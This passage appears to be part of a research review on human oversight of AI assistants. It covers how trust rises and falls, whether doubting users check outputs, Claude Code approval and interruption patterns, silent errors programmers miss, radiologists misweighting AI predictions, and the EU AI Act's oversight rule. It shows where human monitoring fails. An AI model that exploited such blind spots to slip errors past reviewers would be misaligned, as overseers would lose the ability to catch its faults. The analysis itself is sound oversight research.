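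Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 American adults. Participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in random order. They worked with a single simulated assistant, which the researchers set to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

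Beliefs carried over from one task to the next. Two participants who ended one task with beliefs 60 points apart (on a scale of 0 to 100) would start the next about 18 points apart, or about 26 in a simpler analysis. Participants also adjusted their starting beliefs to the task, setting them about 7 points higher for travel and 9 points higher for pictures than for grammar.

People can therefore form partly separate beliefs for each task. An assistant that is good at one task is often good at others, so a user who has just seen it fail repeatedly has some reason to expect less of it elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues call this carry-over irrational because they assume that a rational user would start afresh, which seems too strict. Some of the apparent carry-over may also reflect stable differences between people. Before they saw the assistant do anything, people's beliefs were about 8 points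 higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

Participants also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues asked them in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. The researchers used these answers to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief, and so how far Bayes' rule would move it after each result. Actual beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied.

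Suppose someone believes that an assistant is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen five of its answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule would lower the estimate by 70/6, or about 12 points, to 58%. The typical participant would lower it by about 6 points, to 64%.

This is evidence against the idea that a few errors destroy trust. However, the main analysis estimates a single learning rate for successes and failures, so it could miss a stronger reaction to failures. The setting was also artificial, because grammar checking had only two possible answers, "correct" and "incorrect", and an AI that was right 30% of the time did worse than a coin toss.

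The experiment, like Srinivasan and Thomason's, also removed a major obstacle to calibration by revealing the correct answer after every round. Participants could learn from every error, including those they would have missed on their own. They also saw how the AI had done when they chose not to use it, so nobody could keep an outdated low opinion of it for lack of evidence. Ordinary users get much less feedback, and their beliefs may well be less accurate.

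### Whether trust really swings back and forth

Biswas and colleagues write that users often "oscillate between over- and under-reliance", and suggest that slow learning helps to explain it. But slow learning alone would not cause this oscillation. If an assistant's reliability stays the same, a slow learner's estimate of it gradually approaches the true value from one side, with no general tendency to overshoot.

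Slow learning causes trouble when reliability changes. Suppose trust moves 5% of the way towards each outcome, and a new version of an assistant is right 70% of the time, down from 95%. Trust takes about 14 outputs to fall halfway to the new level, and the user relies on the new version too much in the meantime. If the user notices only 40% of errors, trust will level off at about 88% on average. If the new version is more reliable instead, the user will rely on it too little at first.

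The idea that people swing repeatedly between too much trust and too little is mostly an inference. Experiments on algorithm aversion cover the fall in trust after errors, and research on complacency covers the decline in monitoring when automation seems to work. Together they suggest a plausible cycle, but they don't show that the same people go through it more than once. Srinivasan and Thomason recorded trust after each of 30 problems, which could in principle reveal such a cycle, but they used the ratings to predict reliance and to decide when to intervene. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of trust in automated driving, described research on how people reach calibrated trust as rather scarce.

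To find a cycle in trust, researchers would have to follow people for weeks as they used an assistant whose reliability the researchers knew, without telling participants which answers were wrong. Trust would have to rise above the level that reliability justified, fall below it, and rise above it again. Ups and downs alone wouldn't be enough, since the trust of the user in the first illustration often rises and falls without ever being too high.

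Oversight also depends on whether people's trust rises and falls at the same time. If a million users became complacent and suspicious at different times, some of them would always be checking, and somebody would probably notice a new fault. But a widely reported failure could make most of them suspicious at once, and a long period without another could then leave most of them complacent at the same time.

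## Do people who doubt an assistant check its work?

If a widely reported failure made most users suspicious of an assistant at once, oversight would improve only if many of them began to check its work more. The case for distrust depends on their doing so. But if people decide whether to check based more on effort than on trust, they often would not, since suspicion doesn't make a check any quicker.

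It is hard to observe whether people who doubt an assistant go on to check its work. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a product or finding medical information. The review distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from checking the answer and from relying on it. It also distinguishes trying to check from succeeding. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or checking directly. So when a study finds that people rejected more wrong answers, it often can't show whether they had checked those answers or had just become harder to persuade.

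### Trust and checking in surveys

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, how much they agreed with the statements "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". If doubt leads to checking, people who agree less with the first statement should agree more with the second, and the correlation should be clearly negative. It was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

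About 67% of respondents said they double-checked the chatbot's answers, while only 37% said they generally trusted them. Some people both trusted the answers and checked them. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but still always checked its response. Pyae concludes that people check routinely, as they would proofread, however much they trust the chatbot.

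The result depends partly on five participants who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, perhaps without reading them. Someone who ticks "agree" throughout appears to both trust the assistant and check its work, which pushes the correlation up. Without these five people, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still compatible with no link, but also with a modest tendency for people who trust the assistant less to check it more, as the case for distrust predicts.

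Pyae also measured each attitude with a single question, which tends to make real correlations look weaker. If only half of the variation in the answers to each question reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.15. Pyae acknowledges this and claims only to have ruled out a moderate or strong negative relationship.

More than half of the survey's participants were aged 18 to 24, 70% were students, and about three-quarters worked or studied in computing or engineering. They may have learned to check work as part of their training. The survey also largely missed people who distrust chatbots enough to avoid them.

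People may also exaggerate how much they check, because double-checking sounds responsible. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users said they verified AI content, and a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. These figures are almost the reverse of Pyae's. The surveys covered different people and presumably asked different questions, so none of them reliably shows how much people check.

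A general question about trust may also miss doubts about particular kinds of answers. Of Pyae's respondents, 68% said they always checked facts and 52% numbers, but only 37% creative ideas. They described specific concerns, such as mathematical errors and invented references. Doubt about a particular answer could therefore prompt a check even if generally suspicious people check no more than others.

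Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, which asked about specific tasks. They surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. These were also self-reports, and critical thinking included setting goals and refining prompts as well as checking. But the finding is some evidence that doubt and checking go together within a task, which Pyae's survey could not detect.

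The result for self-confidence fits the view that the effort of checking matters, since people who know a subject can usually check an answer more easily. Lee and colleagues' respondents also mentioned time pressure and unfamiliar subjects as obstacles to thinking critically, and a person with serious doubts can still face both.

Habit may also affect whether people check an assistant's work. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduces a questionnaire on how people approach AI output. High scorers checked more often, used a wider variety of methods and were better at telling true claims from false ones. The link with accuracy is more informative than the link with how often people checked, which is partly circular because the questionnaire itself asks about checking.

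Records of people's behaviour avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave it more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that users may check less because polished work looks finished. However, users may have tested an app or shown a draft to a colleague, which the conversation would not show.

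### Programmers who doubt but don't always check

The most quoted evidence that doubt does not lead people to check is Sonar's 2026 *State of Code Developer Survey* of more than 1,100 professional programmers. Of those surveyed, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's permanent record). Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a commercial reason to publicise how often code goes unchecked.

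At least 48% of respondents doubted AI code but didn't always check it. This figure assumes that everyone who fully trusted the code was also among those who didn't always check. At least half of the doubters therefore didn't always check, which is strong evidence that doubt doesn't guarantee a check.

The survey is much weaker evidence that doubt makes no difference. Only about 4% of respondents, or some 45 people, fully trusted AI code, so there is hardly anyone to compare the doubters with. "Not fully" also covers a wide range of doubt, since a programmer who expects one fault in a thousand lines doesn't fully trust the code either. It would have been better to ask programmers how often they expected the code to be wrong, and to compare those who expected many errors with those who expected few.

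The 48% figure is also easy to misread, because the 52% who don't always check AI code include people who check nearly everything. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* nonetheless states in its headline that nearly half of programmers don't check it. Some of the 52% may skip checks sensibly. Among all respondents, 88% used AI for prototypes, where a fault may do little harm, and 58% used it for services critical to the business. A programmer who checked only the critical code would be counted in the 52%, but could still be following the rule that the expected loss a check prevents should outweigh the effort it takes.

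The survey supports the idea that checking takes a lot of effort. Some 38% said that AI code took more effort to review than their colleagues' code. According to ITPro, 61% also agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. If so, a quick look will miss many faults. Ease of checking also mattered to many programmers in Stack Overflow's survey.

### When a tool requires a check

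An employer or an assistant's maker might try to make checks compulsory, so that they happen whatever the user's attitude. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied CoSLR, a tool that takes this approach to systematic literature reviews, which search for all the relevant studies on a question and summarise their findings. AI agents draft the research questions, build the search and write the report, but a person must approve the search, choose the papers and validate the report.

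Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes, then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two (35%) gave a 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. Twenty-seven rated its usability highly.

Islam and colleagues worry that the qualities that make a tool pleasant to use, such as fluent and well-organised text, also make people feel less need to check it. This is plausible, but the totals can't confirm it, because the 27 people who found the tool easy to use and the 22 who would trust it unchecked could be entirely separate groups. The correlation between trust and expected time savings is more relevant: people who trusted the unchecked output more also tended to expect the tool to save them more time (a correlation of 0.30). However, nobody had completed a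 review, so this expectation may have reflected general enthusiasm for AI.

Saying that one would trust a report is also different from accepting it without looking, especially when nothing depends on the report. The study's main lesson is about how to design compulsory checks. In CoSLR, a user can pass a checkpoint with a single confirmation, so a record of three approvals doesn't show that the user read anything. Islam and colleagues suggest asking users for more effort where an error would do most harm. For instance, the tool might require users to open a cited paper or compare particular claims with the evidence before they can approve the final report.

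### Turning doubt into checking

A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes is the easiest way to encourage checking, but it had the weakest and most mixed results of the methods in Blanchard and colleagues' review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no significant difference to whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims from AI.

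One likely reason is that a general warning applies equally to every answer. Most users already know that assistants make mistakes, and the warning doesn't show them which answers to doubt or how to check them. The disclaimer that reduced over-reliance in Bo and colleagues' experiment generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and participants in some conditions became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

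Sources look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the better results with sources to easier checking, which fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer.

Pointing people to the content most likely to be wrong may work better still. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, the people became better at detecting its errors and deciding when to rely on it in all three fields tested. Suppose an assistant makes five errors in 100 answers, and four of them are in the ten answers that contain legal citations. A user with time to check ten answers would encounter an average of 0.5 errors by choosing at random, but four by checking the ten with citations, without needing to change their general level of doubt.

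There is still little evidence for this approach. No study in the review compared high-risk and low-risk content within the same experiment, so nobody has shown that people check more because they recognise a type of content as risky. Organisations may also be reluctant to say where their assistants fail. Blanchard and colleagues note that organisations that post disclaimers often also promote their systems as reliable, which can suppress the scepticism the disclaimers should encourage.

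Designers can also make people stop and think, even people who don't doubt the assistant. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

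These three obstacles reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for correct advice are estimated from the other two columns, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
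| None | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Shown at once | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Shown after an obstacle | 27% | 67% | 57% |

The obstacles helped considerably when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The obstacles made no clear difference overall, apparently because people also benefited slightly less from correct advice. (The gap between 72% and 67% is small enough to be chance.) Forced pauses therefore make the most sense where following a wrong answer is much worse than missing a right one, as with a drug dose.

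The pauses also helped some people more than others. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who found the best substitution when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that Buçinca and colleagues could not distinguish from no change. But on the easier task of choosing which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

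People found the designs with obstacles more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to whether a design protects people. A company that adds obstacles to a public assistant risks losing users to one that answers immediately. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can itself reduce people's performance. An employer has more freedom to impose pauses and could limit them to high-stakes work.

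The meal experiment measured reliance rather than checking. It scored participants' final choices but did not record whether they had examined the AI's explanation. The pauses might have worked just by giving people time to think about the picture and form their own opinion.

### Experienced users and their agents

Companies that make AI agents can observe some forms of oversight directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action before taking it. Users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

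Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, so the increase in automatic approval may not reflect growing complacency. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and next stopping), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

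Some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who they are rather than from their experience. The analysis of automatic approval covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action.

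Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who approve each step can refuse a bad action when Claude asks, so they don't need to interrupt it. Part of the rise in interruptions may therefore replace refusals rather than add to oversight.

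The two averages also can't show whether the same sessions had both automatic approval and close monitoring. Experienced users still approved some actions by hand in more than half of their sessions. If most interruptions happened in those sessions, the automatically approved sessions might have had very little supervision.

Other evidence suggests that people who delegate more can still supervise effectively. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

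Experts therefore seem able to rescue work that they did not direct step by step. However, Claude itself rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it and what they asked it to verify. The users it classed as experts were, to some extent, those already supervising it well. Expertise in a subject also differs from experience with an agent, so these results don't show that users become better supervisors just by using Claude Code more.

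Monitoring may be less oversight than approval or a different kind, depending on what can go wrong. Approval lets the user stop an action before it happens, but a user who faces dozens of requests may click through them without reading. Monitoring saves effort and lets the user see where the work is heading, but harm may occur before the user steps in. That may not matter much for a program the user can test and restore to an earlier version, but it matters more if the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong customer.

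Anthropic advises regulators not to require human approval for every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has an interest in this advice because it sells an agent that is more convenient with fewer interruptions. But its data also suggest a compromise, in which people approve only irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' use of its models appeared irreversible, so a person would review eight in every 1,000. They would still have to notice when one of the other 992 needed undoing, and they would have no reason to interrupt if the error showed no sign.

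## Does checking find the errors?

A check can miss an error that shows no obvious sign, just as a glance can. It finds the error only if the error changes the check's result and the person interprets that result correctly. For instance, rerunning a program on the example it came with won't reveal an error if the program fails only on other inputs.

The more errors a check can expose, the more a clean result should reassure someone. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and a check would expose 60% of the errors. Of 100 outputs, 90 right ones and 4 wrong ones would pass, so an output that passes has about a 4% chance of being wrong. If the check could not expose any of the errors, the chance would still be 10%. A person who can't tell these two checks apart will feel equally safe after either.

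The earlier examples mostly assumed that a check finds 60% of errors. The real share, d, depends on the error, the check and the person checking.

### Silent errors in AI-written code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch errors in a programming agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some noticed their lapses only afterwards, including one who recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

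In the main experiment, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks, such as working out what members owed after charges and refunds. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it contained a silent error that the tests missed. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on. The researchers told them that the tests covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

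Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the experiment.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the people who missed the error.

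Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The difference by programming skill fits Anthropic's finding that people who know the subject are better at rescuing a session that runs into trouble.

The type of error mattered even more. Nine of 12 participants fixed code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The overall figure of 39% is an average over six errors that the researchers chose, so six others might have given a very different result.

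### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did about each silent error:

| What the participant did | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

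The refund task shows the difference between these checks. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the fault, and a test with cancelled charges would not. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Participants had to ask what the code might get wrong to think of that test.

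Only 6 of the 43 undetected errors survived because the participant made no extra check, so persuading everyone to check something would have helped little. In 23 cases, participants made general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

When participants tested for a risk specific to the task, they fixed the error in 26 of 40 cases (65%). If they had also run such a test in the 29 cases where they made only general checks or none, and had succeeded as often, they would have fixed about 47 of the 71 errors instead of 28. That estimate is probably too high, because people who think of the right test are also likely to be better at interpreting the result.

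After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second half, they fixed 51% of silent errors, up from 28% in the first, although they were no more likely to make extra checks. They may have learned to check better or become used to the tasks. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment, but it would be harder to maintain in a job.

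Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed an error than their confidence was. The sixteen people who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings were no more thorough than those who gave themselves low ones. An employer could learn something from a rating that is unusually low for that person, but not from comparing different people's ratings.

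The employer couldn't learn much by counting keystrokes either. Participants who fixed an error spent 62% of their time on the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong. Measures of eye movement and heart activity did not reliably distinguish good checks from bad ones.

### How long a visible failure helps

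A visible failure might make people check the next output more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. If this pattern is real, a single success can undo the effect of a failure, which is much faster than the gradual recovery of trust in the earlier illustrations.

The evidence is thin because the 11 cases came from six people. The two groups also add up to 13 fixed errors, but the overall rate that Dissanayake and colleagues report implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.046), although it persisted after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each task. They call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

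Seeing a failure also had no overall benefit. Participants fixed 39% of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in the same half of the experiment, and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is imperfect because each person did the three kinds of task in the same order in both halves, so half of the errors counted as "before" had in fact followed a visible failure in the first half.

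### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

Programmers can test code by running it, but many professionals have no similar test. A radiologist who sees an AI's prediction next to a chest X-ray can only compare it with their own reading of the image.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used AI predictions. The radiologists examined X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of particular abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

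The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by accepting its answers, as would Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% tool. Seeing the AI's predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but didn't combine it well with the AI's predictions.

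Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In a simplified form, the model that fitted best was:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI factor)^0.26

The AI factor is how much the AI's prediction, on its own, should multiply the odds. For someone who correctly combined two independent pieces of evidence, both exponents would be 1.

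Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of an abnormality, which is odds of 0.43, and the AI adds independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 4. The correct final probability is about 63%, but the typical radiologist in this model would arrive at about 40%. A doctor who treated every patient above 50% would wrongly leave this one untreated, only because they gave good evidence too little weight.

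The AI's predictions sometimes made the radiologists perform worse because they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, when both were based on the same X-ray. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but that mistake can't explain the harm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who give their own evidence full weight and the AI's too little still gain from its predictions, just less than they could.

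For example, suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist, after considering a faint shadow on an X-ray, puts the chance at 10%. Based on the same shadow, the AI gives 40%. Taken alone, this prediction multiplies the odds by about 2.7, because it raises the chance from 20% to 40%. But if the radiologist has already considered everything the AI's prediction is based on, the right answer is still 10%. Someone who treated the prediction as entirely new evidence would move to 23%, while the weights in the model give about 16%.

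Discounting therefore limits the damage when an AI repeats what a person already knows, and costs accuracy when it adds something new. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how far someone who ignored the overlap would move, compared with how far they should. The last column shows how the AI's predictions changed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdicts, where a negative number is an improvement:

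| Someone who ignored the overlap would move | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| The right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| The right way, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| The wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost cancel out, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average.

Ignorance of the AI's quality does not obviously explain why the radiologists gave its predictions little weight. They had read about its performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought it inaccurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference either. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes similar work led by Susanne Gaube, in which people with long experience in a field sometimes distrusted AI output too much. But a replication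 by Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that radiologists gained more from the AI if they judged their own ability more accurately.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who has not seen the AI's prediction. The AI alone did better when it was confident that a condition was absent, and radiologists did better when the AI was uncertain. For one common abnormality, even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, the best arrangement would involve a radiologist in only 51% of cases, usually without the AI's help.

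This conclusion may not apply to current assistants. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without reasons. The experiment also did not test whether radiologists would learn to use it better over months of practice. Agarwal and colleagues say the result may not hold for generative AI. But the problem of overlapping evidence is more general. A lawyer who checks an assistant's summary by reading the same misleading document may make the same mistake as the assistant, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the summary is right.

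### When errors are rare

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the agent's code was wrong in four of six tasks. Assistants that people use at work are usually wrong much less often, which could make their errors harder to catch. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it doesn't require any false alarms.

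Searchers who rarely find anything may give up sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and a simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that each output leaves a reviewer with some level of suspicion, which averages 0 for sound outputs and 2 for faulty ones, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reviewer reports every output above a threshold. If a false report is as bad as a missed fault, and p is the share of outputs that are faulty, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is:

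threshold = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p)

| Faulty outputs | Best threshold | Faults missed | Sound outputs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 83% | 0.2% |

The reviewer is equally able to tell faulty outputs from sound ones in every row, but misses five times the share of faults in the last row as in the first. This is rational, because most suspicious outputs turn out to be sound when faults are rare.

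The best threshold changes if a missed fault is much worse than a false report. When 2% of outputs are faulty and a miss is 49 times as bad as a false report, the best threshold is 1.0 again. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would then catch about 17 of the 20 faults and wrongly report about 155 sound outputs. An employer who wants this result has to make it acceptable for the reviewer to make that many false reports, which a busy office may not do.

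An assistant that makes fewer errors is still safer, despite the prevalence effect. If the share of faulty outputs fell from 10% to 2%, reviewers would miss about 17 faults in 1,000 outputs instead of about 54. That is a large improvement, though smaller than the fivefold fall in the number of faults. The danger is that an organisation measures what share of faults its reviewers catch when the assistant is poor and assumes they will catch the same share when it is good.

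### Planting known errors

Because real bombs are rare, airports add images of fake ones to the X-rays that screeners see. An organisation could similarly insert errors into AI output and record which ones its reviewers find.

Planting errors makes them more common, which should lower the reviewers' threshold, and gives reviewers feedback that ordinary work does not. It also lets an organisation estimate d. Suppose it plants 20 errors among 1,000 outputs, and its reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 real errors. The reviewers seem to find about 40% of errors, so there were probably about 30 real ones, of which about 18 remain.

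An estimate from 20 planted errors is rough. Finding 8 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 19% to 64%, so the number of real errors could be from 19 to 63. The estimate is also valid only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught between 8% and 75% of silent errors depending on the task, so an organisation that planted only the easy kind would badly overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

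That experiment was a test with planted errors in AI output. Participants did better in the second half, after seeing their results, which suggests that such feedback could improve checking. But the experiment doesn't show that planted errors keep people alert over months when real errors are rare. Reviewers might learn what planted errors look like, or start to treat every strange output as another test. The organisation also has to remove every planted error before anyone relies on the work, which is easier in a report than in an email an agent has already sent.

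### Rules that require a human overseer

Many laws and policies treat human review as a safeguard without requiring evidence that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. The first is that the policies assume people can perform the oversight required of them, when research suggests that they mostly can't. Green describes evidence that automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

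The second flaw follows from the first. A government agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the human overseer as a reason not to worry. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer, who never had a realistic chance of preventing it. On this view, a requirement for human oversight may be worse than none, because it makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt.

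Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both through a democratic process. Green accepts that some changes might improve human oversight, but wants agencies to show that they do.

Working conditions add to the problem. Green points out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Even so, keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

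Green's first criticism needs some qualification. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of silent errors, and the advanced programmers fixed more than half. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. But both experiments support the narrower claim that a person's presence isn't enough to predict how many errors that person will catch.

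### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop it.

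The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

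Awareness of automation bias looks like the weakest part of Article 14. Participants in the programming experiment knew the tests were incomplete but still missed most of the silent errors. General warnings about AI have had similarly poor results. Warning people like the radiologists against relying too much on AI might even do harm by leading them to discount good predictions further.

The other parts of the article fit the evidence better. A person who knows a system's limits is more likely to think of the right test, and one who can interpret its output is less likely to misread the result. Choosing the test and reading the result are two of the points where the programmers' checks failed.

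Defenders of Article 14 can also reply that Green's evidence is a reason to enforce it. The article puts the main duty on the maker and requires effective oversight. If a typical overseer can't catch a system's errors, then the system arguably fails the requirement, and the maker has to improve the design or the checking tools. Human review is only one of the Act's safeguards, alongside rules on accuracy, testing and record-keeping. An overseer may also have information the system lacks, as the radiologists did when they saw a patient's history.

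This reply works only if someone measures effectiveness. Otherwise, a maker could meet the requirement on paper with a stop button, a warning and a named person, which is the outcome Green fears. Regulators could ask for a test with planted errors, run in realistic conditions. It would measure what share of the errors typical overseers catch and how often they overrule correct outputs.

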